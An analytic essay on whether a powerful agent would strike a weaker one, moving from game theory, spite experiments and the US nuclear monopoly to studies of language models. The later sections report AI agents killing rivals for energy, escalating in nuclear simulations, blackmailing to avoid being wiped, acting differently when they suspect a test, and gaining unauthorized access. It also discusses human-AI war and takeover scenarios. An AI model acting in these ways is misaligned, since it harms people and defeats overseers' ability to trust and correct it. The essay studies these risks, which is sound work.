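The more rewarding a surprise attack is, the less doubt about the other side's values it takes to make both sides strike. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.95 and suffering one were worth −0.95, a 5% chance of an unprovoked attack would be enough.

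A player can therefore gain by making itself less threatening. Suppose C has a 60% chance of attacking for no good reason. R will attack first, C will expect that, and both will get 0. But suppose R cannot surprise C, so that attacking while C waits is worth 0 to R. Waiting is then worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to R, so R prefers to wait. C can see this and no longer needs to strike in self-defence. Schelling concluded that a player like R should be willing to pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the players to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the same vault, and said that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

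Fear can grow if people shoot from nervousness rather than calculation. Suppose each of the two men in the house has a 10% chance of firing even if he feels safe, plus half of whatever chance he sees of the other firing. Each man's fear adds to the other's until both have a 20% chance of firing. If each adds four fifths of the other's chance instead of half, both end up at 50%. Schelling thought this described nerves rather than rational choice, but that committees might decide in a similar way, since more members would vote to attack as the danger seemed to grow.

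In *Reciprocal fear and castle doctrine*, the economist Rajiv Sethi (2012) applied the burglar example to American laws that let people use deadly force in more places without first trying to retreat. He was responding to a study by Cheng and Hoekstra, which compared states that passed such laws with states that didn't and found that homicides rose by about 8% and burglaries did not fall. Reciprocal fear would explain that result, since a stranger who may legally shoot is more frightening, but so would the simpler explanation that people shoot more when the law permits it.

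Reciprocal fear requires each side to be able to hurt the other, so it can't explain why A would strike a helpless B. It could matter a great deal earlier, when an AI could threaten humans and humans could still shut it down. Saklakov models this period as a game in which humans either trust an AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The game can end peacefully or with both sides attacking. If the AI has no incentive to prefer cooperation, humans do best to strike first. Humans base this decision on an estimate of the AI's incentives, so they might shut down an AI that would never have fought because it seemed to have no incentive to cooperate.

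In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that earlier writers on AI risk neglected the danger that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Those writers worried that an AI might carry out its instructions in some disastrous way, so they looked for ways to keep it under control. If an AI did see humans as a threat, attempts to control it could bring about the catastrophe they were supposed to prevent.

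*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes Totschnig's model, in which humanity and the AI can each eliminate the other. Each can attack or surrender, and they face a stag hunt like the one in Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Totschnig recommends that humanity surrender first, provided the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

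Suppose peace with a cooperative AI is worth 10 to humanity, extinction 0, and attacking the AI 4 on average, since humans might lose. Surrendering is then better if the AI is more than 40% likely to be cooperative. If humans were nearly sure to win, so that attacking was worth 9, the threshold would be 90%. The recommendation therefore depends on how people value a world without the AI and on a probability that is very hard to estimate, because an indifferent AI has good reason to behave like a cooperative one while humans can still destroy it. Goldstein adds that nobody can yet read an AI's intentions reliably from its internal workings, and lists this among the reasons humans and AIs might go to war by mistake.

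Mossakowski and Grass object that the model is too static. Each side gets one turn and two options, whereas real humans could show over a long period that they were willing to cooperate. Mossakowski and Grass prefer to give AIs more independence gradually, beginning while mistakes are still easy to correct. That would produce more evidence than a single decision to surrender, but the evidence would be weakest on the most important question, which is how an AI would act once it had more power. An AI with little power and much to gain from more of it would take care to behave well.

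### Experiments on fear and spite

Economists have tried to separate fear from spite by letting people destroy one another's money. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. Each student kept the same anonymous partner throughout. After every round, each could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings, at no cost and for no reward.

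In the open version of this "joy-of-destruction" game, students learned exactly what their partners had done. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed up to €1.60, so a student who lost money usually couldn't tell how much of the loss the partner had caused. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one.

This is close to the Bayesian example. The students held back 91.5% of the time when their partners could see what they did and 60.6% of the time when they could hide it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about a third of the restraint in the open version depended on being visible. Someone who had watched only the open version would have thought too highly of the students. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the difference to fear of retaliation, not kindness. Destruction also rose sharply in the final round, after which nobody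 could retaliate.

The researchers thought the students who destroyed money did it mainly because they enjoyed being nasty. Envy seemed a less likely motive because students with lower earnings did not destroy more, and revenge seemed less likely because those who had just suffered heavier losses did not either. But some may have expected their partners to be nasty and decided to destroy money first.

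Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, had people play only once, so no one could retaliate later. Players gave up one unit of money for every five they destroyed. In the open version, 10% of players destroyed money, compared with 25.8% in the hidden version, where chance might have destroyed it anyway. Fear of later retaliation can't explain this gap. Abbink and Herrmann suggested that people feel less guilty about harm that might have happened without them.

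*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review from the University of Reading, reports that among these players, 56.3% of those who destroyed money in the hidden version and 85.7% of those who did so in the open version expected the other player to do the same to them. This suggests that many acted out of fear, but nasty people may also assume that everyone else is nasty.

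Letting only one player strike isolates fear more cleanly. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which Abbink and de Haan let players pay to "deactivate" a partner, which wiped out the partner's savings, cut their future earnings and made retaliation impossible. The rate of destruction was 77.8% when both players had this power, with most of it in the first round, and zero when only one had it. Simunovic and colleagues found similar results in a simpler one-round version, and most of the people who had struck first chose a defence against attack when the researchers offered one. Two other experiments with one-sided power, by Kessler and colleagues and by Chowdhury and colleagues, found more destruction.

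| Experiment | Both players can destroy | Only one player can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 77.8% | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues | About half | 4% |
| Kessler and colleagues | not tested | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | not tested | 11% |

These results suggest that fear is a much stronger motive than spite. Most people who would strike a dangerous stranger leave a harmless one alone. But a minority harm a stranger who can't hurt them, even though they gain nothing by it.

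The experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, with over 400 Americans online, is the closest to the case of A and B, because players could destroy another person's income for free and that person could do nothing about it. One important difference is that the players could not keep what they destroyed, so the only consideration left was how much they cared about the other person. The 11% who destroyed the income presumably put a negative value on the stranger having it, or were curious or bored. The other 89% could have been kind or indifferent, since an indifferent player had no reason to do anything.

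The experiment gives some evidence of how common malice is, but not of how many people would destroy a stranger to take their land. Players in the preventive-war game, who could win money by fighting, attacked far more often. The experiment also shows that malice depends on who the other person is, since both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more when Chowdhury and colleagues revealed the other person's politics.

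*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined such studies in two meta-analyses, one of 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries and the other of 51 studies of the joy-of-destruction game and closely related games. Overall, people destroyed someone else's money in about 30% of cases and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. They did so less often when others could observe them. In the narrower analysis, they also did so less often when they had to pay for it and more often when the victim was an outsider.

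Karakostas and colleagues counted any destruction that brought no financial gain, including revenge and attempts to correct unfair payments, so their 30% figure does not estimate how many people are malicious. The rate was 60% in games built around feuds and 14% in games where people could punish those who had punished them. The same person might destroy in one game but not in another.

Small changes to the setting can also nearly eliminate destruction. Jeon and Mago report that when Müller and colleagues presented the money as a group's common property, hardly anyone destroyed it. Giving participants something else to do also reduced destruction, so some of what looks like spite in the laboratory may be boredom. Bauer and colleagues found that destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the choice to an individual.

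### The American nuclear monopoly

States have rarely had the chance to destroy a major rival that could not retaliate in kind. The United States came closer than most while it was the only country with atomic weapons, from its first test on July 16, 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb strongly influenced American policy, yet the Soviet test surprised even those who had predicted the date roughly correctly.

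American leaders had the motive Fearon describes, since their rival was going to become much more dangerous and they didn't know how soon. Some wanted to act on it. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with heavy use of nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson argued in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy you, and that destroying the force first is therefore self-defence.

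In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this. They sent him the report with the relevant paragraphs bracketed and told him that the decision was political.

The best-known public appeals came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon after, and the head of the Air Force removed him as commandant of the Air War College.

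Some civilians also advocated preventive war, though historians disagree about the position of the most famous, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war against the Soviet Union soon after 1945. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted only to threaten war unless the Soviets met certain conditions, and that he hoped the threat would prevent a war. Russell later misdescribed what he had said, which made it look as though he had something to hide. The two readings may be closer than they sound, because such a threat works only if the other side believes it.

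President Harry Truman rejected preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against relying too much on such recollections, because Truman was describing the late 1940s in terms of a later policy of deterrence. War plans from the time aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, but they were for a war that had already started, and preventive war never became official policy.

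A strike would have been very difficult for the United States, which had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, a popular account, cites a 1945 Army Air Forces study that called for at least 39 to destroy the Soviet war machine. Until 1948, American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases abroad, such as in Britain. The long-range B-36 arrived that year but was unreliable, and the Air Force did not consider it fully operational until 1951.

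Even a successful attack might not have ended the war. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry but probably not break the population's will, and that they might unite people behind their government. Meanwhile, Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe. American planners expected to begin the war by retreating, and by 1948 they hoped to hold the Soviets at the Rhine.

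*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, gives more weight to morality, describing Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason they did not exploit their nuclear monopoly. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made the threat seem less urgent. Early military studies similarly expected the Soviets to avoid a major war for several years.

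The behaviour of the war's advocates supports the moral explanation to some extent. Gentile finds that they were often cryptic about what they wanted, and Anderson redefined attack as defence. People don't usually disguise a proposal unless they expect others to find it shocking. Matthews admitted that he was asking a democracy to reverse its traditional attitude.

But this aversion was to starting a war, not to killing people on the other side. The same government had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in a war that Japan started, and its planners later treated civilian suffering as a bonus in one of their plans for fighting the Soviet Union. The record fits a norm against striking first much better than it fits concern for Soviet lives.

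American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 can't show whether the norm against preventive war would have held if victory had been quick and certain, because American leaders never had that option. Stalin could not have learned much about their values from those four years either, since a government that cared nothing for his people would also have hesitated to start a long war with a few dozen bombs and risk losing Western Europe.

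## What present AI systems do when they could harm others

American leaders never had the chance to attack a rival without risk or loss to themselves, but researchers can offer a language model that choice as often as they like. A language model is an AI trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Researchers describe a situation to it, list the available actions and record which it picks. Most of these experiments use OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The meaning of a harmful choice depends on whether the model could really cause the harm without risk or loss to itself, and on whether it had anything to gain.

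### Games about money

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split, so nobody can punish a greedy player. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a version in which the model starts with 100 points and its partner with none, along with five other games about cooperation and punishment. Across these games, models that reasoned step by step cooperated less than models that answered at once.

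In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided pots of $5 to $15 in either a neutral or an artificially induced sad state. Sadness made the reasoning models more generous but had no consistent effect on the others. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models $100 to divide, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. A model that keeps everything after reading "selfish" may only be following instructions.

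These games are weak evidence of kindness, because a model loses nothing by giving away dollars or points it has no use for. They are also weak evidence about harm, because the other player starts with nothing, so a selfish model withholds a gift but doesn't take anything. The games in which people could wipe out a stranger's income are closer to the case of A and B, and researchers could easily give those to models.

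A player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma makes its partner worse off. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemma games in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents and scored disastrously as a result. Gemini's exploitation of cooperative opponents is the closest of these results to attacking a harmless rival, but those opponents could have retaliated in later rounds.

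### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave models control of agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when its energy runs out. The instructions explain how to collect food, share energy and reproduce. They also state that an agent can kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They set no goal and list no energy use for attacking.

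In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere on the grid. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. The instructions mentioned food, so an agent might also hope to find some in the extra time.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when the prompt mentions a game |
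|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One attacking agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" in the instructions made little difference, but adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from five in six trials to one in six. Scarcity also seems to have mattered, since GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally on a grid with food and up to 60 agents.

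The samples are small, since the reported averages fit six trials for each model and prompt. A model with a 30% chance of attacking in each trial would make no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time. If the sentence about a game made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap as wide as the observed one would appear about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Masumori and Ikegami's text and table are inconsistent about which prompt stopped the attacks.

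The attacks used no energy, but either agent could kill the other, so some attackers may have acted from fear, as people do in experiments where each side can harm the other. One agent justified its attack partly by saying that the other had already attacked it.

The agent could die in the simulation, but the language model controlling it lost nothing when it did. Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that some models learned a genuine survival instinct from human writing. They think GPT-4o attacked less in a "game" because it no longer took the threat to its life seriously.

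Another experiment makes it harder to believe that these agents have an instinct to survive. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a zone of lethal poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe but did so in only a third of trials when it was poisoned, which does look like self-preservation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although in half of its earlier trials it had killed for energy to live longer. It may simply have been responding to whatever each prompt emphasized.

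The models that never attacked also differed from one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away energy that it needed, which an indifferent agent trying to survive would not do. If that generosity was real, it went well beyond the trace of kindness that Christiano's argument requires. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. It could have been indifferent to both the other agent and its own survival, since it was not instructed to stay alive.

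### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they were going to do, and were free to lie. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

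| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the disputed territory, while strategic strikes hit the rival's homeland. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme.

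GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. It used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might have contributed.

The models rarely gave way to threats. After one side took some nuclear action, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. In a game against itself, Claude justified a large escalation by arguing that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked. The Athenians gave a similar reason for refusing to let Melos stay neutral.

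Harming a rival was risky in these games, because the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The models played for fictional stakes, such as territory, reputation or the survival of a regime. The set-up also encouraged aggression by giving one side a risk-tolerant leader and, in some scenarios, warning a rising power that its opportunity might never return. So the 86% figure doesn't estimate how often Claude would strike a helpless rival, but it does show that training a model to be helpful and harmless doesn't make it refuse to play at nuclear war. Payne also cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

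In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns while its regime's survival was at stake. Based on this pattern, Gemini expected its opponent to avoid nuclear weapons on the last turn too. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had meant to exploit its reputation for restraint. Either way, its behaviour while it still had time to wait was a poor guide to what it would do on the last turn.

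### What restraint in a test can show

Test awareness is an AI's suspicion that it is being evaluated. Recent models often suspect this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this suspicion affecting the choices of its Mythos 5.2 model more often than those of other recent Claude models. A model that thinks people are checking its behaviour is like the watched agent in the earlier Bayesian example, whose restraint is very weak evidence of kindness.

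Test awareness would matter less if models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. In the same post, cheema objects that the company says very little about whether suspecting a test makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The difference could be large. Suppose a model does harm in 1% of the situations it thinks are tests and 5% of those it thinks are real. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, its testers will measure a rate of 1.4%, while the rate in real use could be 5%.

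Harmful choices are also weaker evidence when a model knows it is being tested. A model that bombs a city it knows is simulated kills nobody, and people who are not murderers often do the same in war games. But a model can be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

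### Whether trained restraint carries over

Even a model whose restraint is sincere learned it in a limited range of situations, and it might not behave the same way in new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests in which a model could achieve its aims by harming someone. In one, the model reads a fictional company's email and learns that the employee about to wipe the model is having an affair. It could try to protect itself and its assigned goal by blackmailing him, which would take only a single email. In other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

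Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to do harm in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

The researchers got about the same improvement by training the model on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice but never has to act. This took about 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models read, compared with about 85 million for the direct method. The quality of the advice was crucial. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of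 harmful choices was 19%.

Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader set of audits, while training directly on similar dilemmas did not. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training survived later training with rewards.

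Kutasov and colleagues think the model had been treating the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would. The model did more harm when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. Their explanation would also help explain why one sentence about a game had such an effect on GPT-4o. It gives some support to Levin's worry that a superintelligence might slip into a malicious persona, because if restraint belongs to a character the model has learned to play, it may disappear when the model starts playing another.

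Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found more evidence that training can carry over to new settings in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

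Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models. He thinks developers need to look inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

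Such incidents show that trained restraint can fail where real people are affected, but not how often or why. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training carried over poorly to new situations, and they had to try many alternatives to find some that did better. None of these methods had to work in situations very different from those in training. Advising a user about a dilemma is quite unlike facing one, but both involve ordinary people in ordinary offices, and neither gives the model a chance to take over the world.

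### Training in a world that never responds

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI leaves out something cooperation requires. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. They call today's methods solipsistic because developers train a model on a fixed body of text, then against a fixed measure of good answers, and then score it on fixed tests. None of these changes in response to what the model does.

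In standard reinforcement learning, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. This probability doesn't depend on the AI's strategy. But once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adjust to it. The probability then depends on the AI's strategy, π, and Trivedi and colleagues write it as *P*π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The more an AI exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

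Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure more tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. One Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, though every system has done what its makers asked. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process through which a society reaches good arrangements and avoids bad ones like this. They think an AI can't become cooperative in this sense just by getting better at tasks.

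A superintelligence may not be able to solve this problem by predicting how everyone would respond. One argument is that nobody has data on how the world would react to a system that has never existed, and that people who know about a prediction can act to defeat it. Even perfect predictions would not be enough in an open society, because people expect a say in decisions that affect them and resist when they have none.

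Trivedi and colleagues would test AIs against opponents that adapt to them, so that a score reflects how the whole group behaves. They would design institutions, such as reputation systems and market rules, together with the AIs that will use them. They would also measure how AI affects human skills, since people who forget how to do a task can't supervise it properly.

They deny that competition alone will make AIs cooperative. Like Millidge, they think this requires agents that meet repeatedly, recognize one another and can punish cheats. But AIs often deal with each other anonymously, and their developers can retrain them at any time. When researchers have language models set prices for competing sellers, the models learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The sellers benefit at their customers' expense. AIs might similarly benefit at humans' expense by agreeing to divide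 up human property.

In Payne's crisis game, the models escalated even though their opponents adapted on every turn. Contact with responsive opponents is therefore not enough to prevent escalation. This doesn't refute Trivedi and colleagues, because the models had not trained in a setting with such opponents.

The argument has a more basic limit for an agent that can strike at no cost, because it depends on other parties pushing back. If A destroyed everyone who might adapt to it, its world would become predictable again, and the mismatch between training and reality would largely disappear. An AI that found its neighbours hard to predict might even see this as a reason to get rid of them. Training with adaptive partners might teach an AI to value cooperation for its own sake, or only to cooperate with those who can cause trouble.

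### Systems that could win

None of these experiments gave a model the power to destroy humanity or any reason to think it had that power, so they provide almost no direct evidence about what a model that had it would do. GPT-4o's attacks do show that ordinary training doesn't reliably stop a model from killing for gain in a story. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in the same situation, which shows that the situation doesn't lead every model to kill.

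Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely run experiments on these, since a single failure might be the catastrophe they want to prevent. They have to study the AI in safe situations and infer how it will behave in dangerous ones, which works only if the AI isn't pretending to be well behaved.

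Even a perfect record in realistic tests would leave some doubt. A model that did harm in 0.3% of such tests on average would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without doing any. A dominant AI could strike on any day, and if it had an independent 0.3% chance of doing so each day, it would have about a 67% chance of striking within a year. More tests could rule out such a rate, but only for situations similar to the tests.

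Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks well of present models but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He says that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
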